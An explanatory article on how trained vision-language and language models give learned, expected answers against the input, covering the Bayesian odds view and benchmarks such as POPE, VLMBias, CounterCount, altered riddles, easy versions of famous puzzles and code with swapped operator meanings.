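# When Learned Expectations Override the Input in Trained AI Models

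## What it means for a learned expectation to override the input

AI models learn from large collections of text and images, and much of what they learn is which things usually go together. Birds have two legs, stop signs have eight sides, and a remote control tends to be near a television. Most inputs fit these patterns, so a model that relies on them is usually right. When an input does not fit, a model sometimes gives the usual answer anyway. This happens with riddles and program code as well as pictures. The simplest cases come from vision-language models, which are language models that also receive images.

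*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives one such case. Models are shown a picture of a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs are visible. They often answer "2", even though the third leg is in plain view and the question concerns only the picture. The mistake is hardly random, since peacocks normally have two legs.

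### Terms

*Co-occurrence* means how often two things appear together in a model's training data. For example, laptops, mice and keyboards often appear in the same photograph. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that models describing a picture tend to add objects that often appear alongside the ones shown. Researchers call this *object hallucination*, which means naming or confirming an object that is not in the image.

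A *prior* is what a model has learned from training data to expect before it takes the present input into account. Some priors come from text alone. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model can learn from written sources that the US flag has 50 stars, and may apply that fact to questions about images. Other priors concern how things look, such as the poses in which objects usually appear. A prior is a property of the trained model, so it may or may not match co-occurrence, which is how often things appear together in the data.

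The *prior answer* is the answer expectation favours, and the *grounded answer* is the one the input supports. For the peacock, these are "2" and "3". *Prior override* is the error of giving the prior answer when the input supports a different one. The term excludes other errors, such as answering "4", and correct answers that match the expectation, such as "2" for an ordinary peacock.

One way to measure a model's prior is to remove the image and have the model answer from the text alone. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence about women playing a game on the beach, with the name of the game left blank. In the accompanying photograph, the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. From the sentence alone, a model may well fill in "volleyball". The researchers score the strength of the prior by dividing the probability of the model's text-only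 answer by the sum of that probability and the probability of the correct word. A score near 1 means the model assigns the correct word far less probability than its text-only answer.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) likewise asked a model each question without the accompanying image. When they compared six models this way, agreement on the prior answer fell below 80%. So a researcher who picks the "obvious" answer in advance will sometimes pick one that the model under test does not favour.

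### The odds rule

Bayes' rule, a standard result of probability theory, states how an expectation and a piece of evidence should combine. For two competing answers it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of the two answers before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one answer is true, divided by its probability if the other is.

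Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior odds of the peacock having two legs rather than three are 999 to 1, and that the image is 100 times more probable if the bird has three legs than if it has two. The likelihood ratio for two legs is then 1/100, and the posterior odds are 999 × 1/100 = 9.99, or about 10 to 1. The probability of two legs is therefore still 9.99/10.99, or about 91%.

The image has shifted a lot here, since the probability of three legs rose from 0.1% to about 9%. But someone who looks only at the top answer finds "2" before and "2" after. To change it, the evidence would have to favour three legs by more than 999 to 1. At 10,000 to 1 the result flips, with about 91% on three. (There is no mistake in the arithmetic at any point, which is where the defence of expectation-based answers begins.)

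The idea that perception combines evidence with expectation is much older than AI. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) credits early researchers of human vision, including Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, with anticipating it. In the paper's example, several solid objects could have produced a circle in an image, but only a sphere has a high prior probability.

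Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes the rule easier to test. On the natural-log scale, the peacock's prior favors two legs by 6.9 and the image favors three by 4.6, so two legs still leads by 2.3. Ma and colleagues measure an image's contribution on the same scale, as the log-odds of the correct answer with the image minus the log-odds without it. For Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, the median contribution was 10.82, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 50,000. Yet the model kept the answer it gave without the image on 43% of the questions where that answer was wrong. The image's contribution varied widely, especially in the larger models, with many questions on which it changed the odds enormously and many on which it barely changed them.

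In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested how well the additive rule predicts what models do. They gave four models a question with a text passage and an image that supported different answers. They blurred the images, replaced words in the passages and recorded how each model's preference changed. Their version of the rule multiplies the evidence from each source by a fitted weight before adding it to the prior. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source, then predicted new cases with both degraded. The rule accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in preference for three of the models and 69% for the fourth.

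Weights of this kind also affect the peacock example. If a model gave the image half its proper weight, evidence of 100 to 1 would count as only 10 to 1, and the probability of "2" would be 99%. With a weight of 1.5, the two answers would be almost equally likely. The same wrong answer can therefore result from a strong prior, weak evidence, or strong evidence that is given too little weight.

None of this shows that a model computes Bayes' rule. The rule relates inputs to outputs, and quite different internal processes could produce the same relation. Barua and colleagues note that a model that blends two sources can behave like one that switches to whichever is more confident, though in their data the switching rule predicted clearly worse. In one of the four models, Qwen3.5, the prior had only about half to two-thirds of the weight that Bayes' rule implies. Their experiments also set a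 passage against an image and did not vary the learned priors independently, so the good fit applies to the peacock example only by analogy. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) likewise fits rules of this family to language models, which it treats as "essentially a black box".

### How a vision-language model produces an answer

*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant design, which joins an image encoder to an existing language model. The encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), each describing one patch of the image. A small component, the projector, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens (words and pieces of words). The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the question's tokens. Its layers carry information from earlier positions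 in the sequence to later ones, so information from the image reaches the position where the answer will appear.

At the end of the stack, the internal state at the last position goes to the *language model head*. This final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its *logit*. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

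probability of token *i* = exp(logit of *i*) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The model then outputs the most probable token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the total in the formula, so the difference between two tokens' logits equals the log-odds between them. If the logit for "2" is 2.3 higher than the logit for "3", then "2" is about ten times as probable, as in the peacock example. Whatever happens in the layers, the picture and the training affect the choice between "2" and "3" only through this difference.

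Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observed a learned expectation at this stage in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*. They recorded the logits of models, now some generations old, as the models captioned a picture containing a remote control, a bed and a person. "TV" and "laptop" were not in the picture, but they received higher logits than other absent objects that rarely appear with a remote control.

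An expectation could in principle enter earlier, because training shapes every component. The language model has usually been trained on far more text than the combined system has on image-text pairs. The output alone is not enough to determine which component decided the result.

### Why ordinary inputs cannot reveal the error

A model asked how many legs a peacock has in a picture can reach the right answer in two ways. It can recognise the bird and recall how many legs peacocks have, or it can find the legs in the picture and count them. Both methods give "2" for an ordinary peacock, so even a perfect score on such pictures doesn't show which one the model used.

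A *counterfactual input* is an image, text or program altered so that the two routes lead to different answers, the prior answer and the grounded answer. The alteration has to be small so that a drop in accuracy can be attributed to it. Wang and colleagues, for example, turn an octagonal stop sign into a diamond-shaped one and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. They also generate their ordinary images with the same software as the altered ones, so that an artificial look cannot explain a difference in accuracy. Two people who do not know the intended answer must then agree on what each image shows. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) pairs original and altered images in a similar way and extends the method to medical images.

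The question must also make clear whether it is about the input or the general case. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses pictures of things like a blue strawberry. The right answer is "blue" if the question is about the strawberry in the picture, and "red" if it is about strawberries in general. Li, Li and colleagues showed a model a watermelon with a red rind, told it to ignore the image, and asked for the main colour of a watermelon's outer shell. The model wrongly answered "red". This is the reverse of prior override, so models don't always favour what they learned over the input.

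Ma and colleagues criticize altered images because many show physically impossible things, which mixes reliance on priors with the separate problem of reasoning about the impossible. They prefer scenes that are rare but real. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When they asked models what the boy had written, most answered 114. The researchers also found that models could correctly answer over 15% of the items in existing tests of this kind without the image. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, some came from questions that hinted at the oddity, and some were correct because the model's prior happened to be the "surprising" answer.

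Accuracy on counterfactual inputs therefore needs to be reported alongside a second measure. Vo, Dang and colleagues, who built the counting benchmark VLMBias, use the *bias rate*, which is the share of responses to counterfactual inputs that match the prior answer. A model can have poor accuracy and still have a low bias rate if its wrong answers are spread across many different answers.

### Telling prior override from other failures

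Even an answer of "2" for the three-legged peacock does not show that an expectation outweighed the evidence. The model may lack the knowledge to understand the question and be guessing. Or its perception may be poor. If the encoder loses the third leg, or the model cannot count reliably, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the prior determines the answer. The error is prior override in the full sense only if the model had usable evidence for "3" and still answered "2".

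*VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) separates these causes with a sequence of tests. In one example, an altered image shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. Given an ordinary picture of the statue, the model must first show that it knows the statue holds a torch. It must also confirm that the altered image contains the Statue of Liberty and deny that it contains an umbrella. Then it receives the altered image with a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword, and must judge statements according to that sentence. This step identifies models that will not contradict common sense even when instructed to. The final test presents the altered image without the sentence, and the benchmark attributes a failure there to the prior only if the model has passed all the earlier tests. Each test includes a true and a false statement, and the model must judge both correctly, so it cannot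 pass by always answering "True".

However, the perception test asks only about the statue, so a model could pass it without making out the sword. Wang and colleagues address this better by testing the same visual skill on abstract shapes, where a model has no reason to expect a particular answer. If a model can count shapes but not a peacock's legs, weak counting is a less likely explanation, though a leg in a lifelike picture is probably harder to pick out than a shape.

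Fang and colleagues break the perception question into stages. For the beach photograph, they ask whether anyone is playing soccer, whether the women are playing it, and whether the women are playing volleyball. They looked at cases where seeing the photograph had not corrected a model's text-only answer. In these cases Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, scored 92.9% on whether the right activity was present, but only 16.1% on rejecting the wrong pairings of people and games. It is not obvious whether to call the low score poor perception or prior override, and the border between the two may not be sharp. Fang and colleagues say that their stages divide up the task and are not a claim about steps inside the model.

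### The rival explanations

Researchers explain these errors in four main ways. The first is that a model gives the answer that most often accompanied similar material in its training data. The second is that the encoder preserves too little of the image for the later layers to use. The third, which competes with the second, is that the evidence reaches those layers but the model fails to use it. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li et al.) calls this "utilization failure" to distinguish it from "perception failure". The fourth is that training never required the model to use the image, because it could score well from the wording of the questions alone.

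## Tests with images: missing objects and altered counts

### Captions that mention absent objects

Researchers were measuring object hallucination before today's vision-language models existed. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied small networks that wrote one-sentence captions. They proposed a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two versions:

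CHAIR per object = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

In one example, a network captioned a photograph of a woman talking on a phone as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". Of the three objects in the caption (woman, phone and bench), only the bench is missing from the photograph, so the caption's score per object is 1/3, or 0.33. A second network's caption left out the bench and scored 0. CIDEr, a standard measure that compares a caption's wording with captions people have written, still gave the caption with the bench a higher score, 0.87 against 0.54.

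Computing CHAIR requires a list of what each picture contains. Rohrbach and colleagues used MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs for which people have written captions and outlined 80 kinds of objects. They counted an object as present if people had outlined it or mentioned it in a caption. The networks mentioned an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. For nearly all of them, the most common absent object was a dining table, often mentioned after a word such as "sitting".

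To look for the cause, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two more networks, one that predicted objects from the picture alone and one that predicted each word from the preceding words alone. When captioning a picture of a plate of broccoli, one network added "a fork". This was the word-only network's first guess, but the picture-only network did not predict a fork. In general, the more a captioning network hallucinated, the better its errors agreed with the word-only network. This is early evidence that expectations from language cause such errors, although it is only a correlation across a handful of networks.

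CHAIR scores can change substantially with small changes in the prompt, as Li and colleagues showed in their 2023 study of co-occurrence. They asked LLaVA, an early vision-language model, for "a short caption" of each picture and then for "a brief description", which means almost the same thing. The score per object rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and the captions grew about 40% longer. A model can also improve its score by mentioning less. In addition, CHAIR counts a wrong guess from context the same way as a plain misidentification.

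### Questions about absent objects

Li and colleagues replaced captions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. The absent objects come from one of three sets. The *random* set includes any objects missing from the picture, the *popular* set contains the missing objects most common in the whole collection, and the *adversarial* set contains the missing objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the picture.

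The best of the five models, InstructBLIP, scored 88.7% on the random set, 81.4% on the popular set and 74.4% on the adversarial set. It recognized objects that were present about equally well on all three sets, but the share of absent objects it correctly identified as absent, calculated from the published figures, fell from about 84% to 69% and then 55%.

The odds rule explains why the third set is hardest. When a model is asked whether a kitchen contains a giraffe, expectation and picture both favour "no", so it can answer correctly without using the picture. A popular object has higher prior odds in any scene. But if the picture shows a dining table and the question is about an absent chair, the table raises the odds of "yes", and the model needs stronger evidence of absence to answer "no". Captions show the same pattern. When four models described pictures containing a dining table,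 56% to 66% of the absent objects they mentioned were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

POPE has problems of its own. Three of the five models answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions, whatever the object. Such a model gets about 50% accuracy, but POPE's main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects the model confirms). For a model that always answers "yes", precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67. LLaVA's scores of 0.67 to 0.69 are therefore hardly better than no test at all. The adversarial objects are also the likeliest to be in a photograph without a label, in which case the "wrong" answer is right. (POPEv2, a later version, masks known objects out of the pictures.)

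Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, object that neither CHAIR nor POPE can separate errors caused by poor perception, learned co-occurrence and false assumptions in the question. Their test, HalluScope, has four questions per picture. For a baseball scene, the first three are whether there is a bat (present), a statue (absent and unexpected) and a baseball cap (absent but expected), and the fourth is what logo appears on the cap. They choose the expected object by pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio of how often two objects appear together to how often they would by chance. This prevents an object from ranking high just because it is common, as it can with POPE's raw counts.

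InternVL3.5-8B, an open-weight model, confirmed 98.6% of the present objects and denied 94.1% of the unexpected absent ones, but denied only 64.9% of the expected absent ones. When a question falsely assumed that an object was present, the model rejected the assumption 41.6% of the time. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that perception is mostly sound and that the wording of the question causes the most errors. The second conclusion is well supported, since the picture and the absent object stay the same when the wording changes. The first is less secure, because a bat is easy to spot and a statue is easy to rule out, but a baseball cap may be hard to rule out by sight. The specialised object detector that helped build the test also wrongly reported a cap in that scene, and a second check removed it.

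### VLMBias: altering the picture

POPE and HalluScope ask about ordinary photographs, whereas VLMBias, which Vo and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, uses counterfactual images. VLMBias covers seven domains, and the table gives the average accuracy and bias rate of five models on each.

| Domain | What was altered | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.12% | 94.14% |
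| Car and shoe logos | Number of stripes, circles or other elements | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | In half the images, the usual answer made false | 50.87% | 49.05% |
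| Patterned grids | One cell made to break the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Mean of the seven | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

For the animals, a language model listed 100 well-known species, and an image generator drew each from the side and then added a leg. People discarded the unclear results, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Image generators also made the pictures of logos on realistic cars and shoes, while code drew the flags, boards, illusions and grids. Vo and colleagues used every image at three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images. Average accuracy varied little with size. It was 15.4% at the smallest size and 18.3% at the largest.

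Vo and colleagues deliberately keep their questions neutral. They ask "How many legs does this animal have?" or tell the model to count the legs, and they call the Nike swoosh a "stylized curve" to avoid naming the brand. Earlier tests often put the false expectation into the question, so a wrong answer could come from the wording.

The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025. On 66 unaltered pictures, they correctly identified every subject and gave every usual count. On the benchmark, their average accuracy ranged from 13.88% for GPT-4.1 to 20.25% for o4-mini. GPT-5, a later model, reached 30.72%.

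The illusions raise the headline average accuracy. They call for "yes" or "no", so guessing gives 50%, and half of them are unaltered. Without them, mean accuracy falls to about 11% and the bias rate rises to about 80%. On the altered illusions alone, accuracy was 23.74%. The patterned grids differ because Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so no model could have learned them in training, and the expected answer comes from the neighbouring cells. A model that copies the neighbours is overlooking a detail, but this isn't prior override in the usual sense.

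The pictures seem clear enough for people to count correctly if they have time. In a test with 78 people, those who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. With only 0.2 seconds, accuracy was 50%, and 34% of the answers gave the usual number of legs, so people also make this error when they get only a glimpse.

A third question was yes-or-no, for example, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy was 100% on original images and 25.11% on altered ones. This gap is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the right answer was always "yes" for an original and "no" for an altered image. A model that tends to answer "yes", like the three in POPE, would show the same pattern without any belief about legs.

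### What changed the VLMBias results

Removing the background had the largest effect. Vo and colleagues cut the subject out of its surroundings in the photographic images and redrew the abstract ones without most of their familiar context. Accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The researchers infer that the surroundings prompt the model to give the familiar answer.

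The bias rate fell about twice as far as accuracy rose, so when the models stopped giving the expected count, they gave a different wrong answer about half the time. These other errors rose from about 7% of responses to about 27%. Removing the background also isolates the parts to be counted, which makes them easier to find, so the accuracy gain may reflect better perception as well as a weaker expectation.

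Writing the subject's name above the picture is a cleaner manipulation because it leaves the original content unchanged. With "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion" printed at the top, average accuracy dropped by 4.49 points to 12.56%, and o3 and o4-mini each dropped by over 6 points. This is good evidence that a verbal cue can make models more likely to give the familiar answer, though the effect is modest compared with the overall failure, since average accuracy was only about 17% without the name.

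Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely on the picture raised accuracy by only 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by only 2.70. Repetition didn't help much either. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 five times, about 93% of the time the models gave their most frequent answer to a question.

They also compared accuracy with the amount of reasoning a model wrote before answering. On the questions they analysed, accuracy rose with length to about 40% and then declined, while the bias rate kept falling. They call the decline "overthinking". This does not show that extra reasoning causes errors, because the models set their own reasoning length and may well write more on harder questions. o3 wrote no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions. A version of o4-mini that could crop and enlarge images became more accurate the longer it worked,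 but it used those tools on fewer than 30% of the questions.

### CounterCount: small numbers and marked regions

A wrong count on a Go board with 20 lines is weak evidence that a model relied on an expectation, because counting 20 lines is hard anyway. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to VLMBias in *CounterCount*, and also criticize its narrow range of edits. They keep most counts small, where a lack of counting skill should matter least, and use more varied edits, such as a rabbit with four ears, a giraffe with five heads and a Pikachu with no red cheeks.

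CounterCount has 554 pairs of images, covering 379 subjects and 228 kinds of countable part. For each pair, an image generator made an ordinary picture and then edited it to change only the number of one part. People checked every pair. The main test is multiple choice. For a parrot with four legs instead of two, the options might be two, three, four and five. There are no yes-or-no questions because models tend to answer "yes".

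Alzahrani and colleagues also marked the pixels that matter for the count. Software outlined the whole subject, people drew a box around the altered part, and the researchers used the area where the two overlapped. They then matched these pixels to the encoder's image patches. Researchers can use these labels to blur everything except the counted parts, or to examine how much a model uses those parts.

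On CounterCount, average accuracy across 16 models fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on altered ones. Models gave the usual count in 39.1% of their answers to altered images and made other errors in 11.4%, so 77% of the errors matched the usual count. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match about 33% of the time. When models had to write the number themselves, accuracy on altered images was slightly lower, at 46.8%. These figures cannot be compared with VLMBias's 17.05% to measure progress, because the models, edits and question formats all differ.

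People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The comparison somewhat favors them, because each human answer is the majority vote of 25 people who had passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew that odd counts could appear. But when Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images had been altered, accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%, still far below the human scores.

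The bias rate was much higher when the edit removed parts (64% to 67%) than when it added them (22% to 36%). Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. Another possible reason follows from the odds rule. A picture with three visible legs could show a four-legged animal with one leg hidden, but a picture with five visible legs could not. The evidence against the usual count is therefore often weaker after a removal, which makes the usual answer a little more reasonable.

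Several changes moved the results in the expected direction, though not far:

- Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points and lowered the bias rate by 4.8.
- Letting four of the models reason before answering raised accuracy by 3.8 points.
- Replacing a name in the question, such as "parrot", with "animal" changed almost nothing, presumably because the picture already identifies the bird.

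The marked regions also let Alzahrani and colleagues measure how much attention models gave to the altered part of each image. In a language model, *attention* is the set of weights that determine how much each position draws on the others. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the altered part received 35.2% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Because easy pictures may lead to both more attention and more right answers, the researchers also increased attention to the altered part directly. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models. This is an upper estimate because they picked the best of 12 settings for each model. The gain suggests that some of the needed information was available and underused, but it is small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered images.

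### Bias or inability to count

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that if models merely could not count, their errors would be spread over many numbers. This does not follow, because a model that cannot make out the legs also gives the usual number. A high bias rate therefore does not show how much the model had seen.

The perfect scores on ordinary pictures don't show that a model can count, since it can get them from memory. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, but there was no such decline on ordinary images. That fits with models recalling familiar counts and having trouble with unfamiliar ones, and it implies that counting skill affects the results even in a test designed to exclude it.

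Models also miscount when there is no familiar number to recall. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports counting failures on synthetic Go boards when the quantities exceed those seen in training. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on internal activations, could still recover the quantity from the models' visual features. So a model may encode a quantity but fail to turn it into a number.

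Moondream-2B, a very small model trained to point at objects and count the points, scored 74.36% on the altered animals in VLMBias, where the five large models averaged 2.12%. The pictures therefore show the extra legs clearly enough for a small model to count them, but this doesn't establish what the larger models perceived.

A better control is to test one model on the same counting problem with and without a familiar subject. Vo and colleagues did this with LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. It had to tell five rectangles from four, and five-legged animals from four-legged ones, in tasks where guessing gives 50%. It scored 65.52% on the rectangles and 49.71% on the animals, answering "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged ones. Rectangles are visually simpler than legs, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the model seems both to count badly and to almost always give the usual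 number for a familiar animal.

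## Tests with text and code: altered riddles and redefined symbols

A model that miscounts an animal's legs in an image may not have seen them clearly. Text questions mostly remove this doubt, because a language model receives every word. The counterfactual input in these tests is a well-known puzzle with a few words changed, or a program whose symbols have new meanings. Prompts can also contradict a learned fact, such as the name of a country's capital, but it is less clear that the model should follow the prompt in those cases.

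### Riddles with the trick removed

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) had the cowboy leave on Monday, which removes the puzzle. They assembled 30 such pairs, each with a real riddle and a nearly identical question with a plain answer.

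The researchers asked nine models each question ten times, always on its own, and requested one answer with a one-sentence explanation. None of the models used extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. A hundred people each answered six questions, three of each kind, and the researchers left out riddles that a person already knew.

| | Real riddles | Trick removed |
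|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the real ones, by very different amounts, while people did better. The scores include some valid answers the researchers had not planned for, such as a horse called Sunday that leaves on a Monday. Counting only the planned answers lowers people's score on real riddles to 36.7%, but the pattern stays the same.

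On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors involved what Fascendini and colleagues call inventive reasoning, such as a pun or a hidden meaning. This percentage differs from a bias rate because it also counts tricks that a model made up. It suggests that the form of a riddle makes models look for a trick, which is broader than expecting a particular answer to one riddle.

It is reasonable to look for a trick in a question that ends with "How is this possible?", because the wording does suggest that something needs explaining. The researchers reply that models should still check whether the content calls for a trick, and people who read the same words usually took them literally. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because people saw a mix of tricky and plain questions and could take their time, while the models were given one question at a time and answered without writing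 out any steps.

### Recalling the original

The real riddles are widely available online, so models may have memorized them. To check, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and told it to continue the riddle word for word. They scored the match from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words shared with the real text, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached this level on 43% of the riddles, and Qwen3.5 on 3%.

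The researchers then compared recall with accuracy. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of answering the altered twin correctly were 0.76 times as high. For example, an 85% chance of solving the original would become about 89%, and a 50% chance on the twin would become about 43%. Differences in how easy the riddles were to understand are unlikely to explain this result, because an easier riddle would tend to raise both scores.

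This is still a correlation, because nobody changed what the models had memorized. Famous riddles may also differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as having a more recognizable style. And a model that can recite a riddle can still answer the altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it got 86.0% of the altered ones right, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.6%.

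### Famous puzzles made easy

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed 97 well-known logic puzzles just enough to make the answers obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles".

One of the original puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. Can they all end up the same color? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to become one color, the other two counts must both reach zero, which is possible only if they start out differing by a multiple of 3. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair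 off and all turn maroon, and the answer is yes.

All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals, by 13 to 62 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%.

Four people then read the solutions from eight of the models, looking for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. Calculated from the published counts, 73% to 91% of each model's wrong solutions contained such leftovers, and 28% to 60% were practically the solution to the original. The second range is close to a bias rate, but it is a share of errors rather than of all responses. Right answers could also contain leftovers. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but used a version of the original argument about multiples of 3 and never mentioned that the two equal groups could pair off.

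As a control, Malek and colleagues also reworded 64 of the unpuzzles, changing the setting but keeping the logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams when they meet. If the familiar wording causes the errors, this change should raise scores, and it did for all nine models compared, by 5 to 19 points. On average, the models scored 68% on the originals, 52% on the unpuzzles and 62% on the reworded versions.

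The new wording closed about two-thirds of the gap between originals and unpuzzles. But the models still got 38% of the reworded versions wrong, so only about a fifth of the errors went away. Such a small reduction is hard to reconcile with the leftovers found in most wrong solutions. Perhaps a model can recognize the chameleon puzzle even when it is about football, and the control therefore misses some of the recall. Or perhaps a model falls back on steps it remembers when it can't solve a puzzle, and would have been wrong without them too.

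Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles so that the familiar answers no longer fit. They report near-perfect accuracy on the originals. On the variants, six commercial models scored from 29.5% (GPT-4o) to 59.7% (o3), and five small open models scored from 22.1% to 49.7%.

These scores are harder to interpret because some variants are themselves tricky. In the usual version of one riddle, a dog crosses a river without getting wet because the river is frozen. The variant takes place on a hot day in heavy rain, and one form asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. A model could get this wrong because it recalls the frozen river or because it misses the new joke.

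### Swapped function names in Python

With code, running the program shows what the right answer is. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used this to test models that are now long out of date. Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions, as in this example:

```python
len, print = print, len   # each name now calls the other function

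def show_length(items):
    """Display how many items there are."""
    print(len(items))     # the habitual completion
```

After the first line, `len` displays things and `print` measures their length. The last line is what a programmer would normally write, but it now crashes because `len(items)` displays the list and returns `None`, which has no length for `print` to measure. The correct line is `len(print(items))`.

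The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code and added a swap of this kind to each. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the original code and the corrected code. Every model gave the original code a higher probability every time, and in some model families the difference was greater for larger models.

This test is hard because a line like `len(print(items))` almost never appears in ordinary code. As with the three-legged peacock, the evidence could shift the odds a lot without changing the model's top answer.

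In a second, more informative version of the test, the researchers showed chat models both programs and asked which was correct, so random guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two early Claude models did so 10% to 18% of the time. Scores that far below chance mean that the models consistently favored the familiar code. Failing to understand the swap would not be enough to produce them.

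### Exchanged meanings and unfamiliar symbols

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested newer models and gave them the rules in full. Their programs are in a small language that resembles C. The prompt contains formal rules for what every symbol does, and the model has to predict the final value of each variable. The researchers changed the symbols in two ways:

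- **Exchanged meanings.** Familiar operators trade places, so that + means subtraction and − means addition. Multiplication trades with division, "less than" with "greater than", and "and" with "or".
- **New symbols.** Characters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script stand for the ordinary operations.

A model has almost no prior about what new symbols mean, so it has to rely on the rules. When familiar symbols exchange meanings, its prior conflicts with the rules. This conflict can also arise in ordinary code, since many languages let programmers redefine + for their own data types.

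To check that models could read the rules, the researchers had them match individual rules with descriptions in plain English. Most models were almost perfect at this in all conditions, but recognizing one rule is much easier than applying dozens in a row.

The table shows accuracy on short programs, with a median length of 19 lines. The first two rows are averages for the same four models, answering directly in the first row and writing out their steps in the second. The other models are reasoning models, trained to write out long reasoning before they answer.

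| | Ordinary symbols | New symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, answering directly | 28% | 12% | 5% |
| Same four, writing out steps | 75% | 50% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93% | 72% | 21% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

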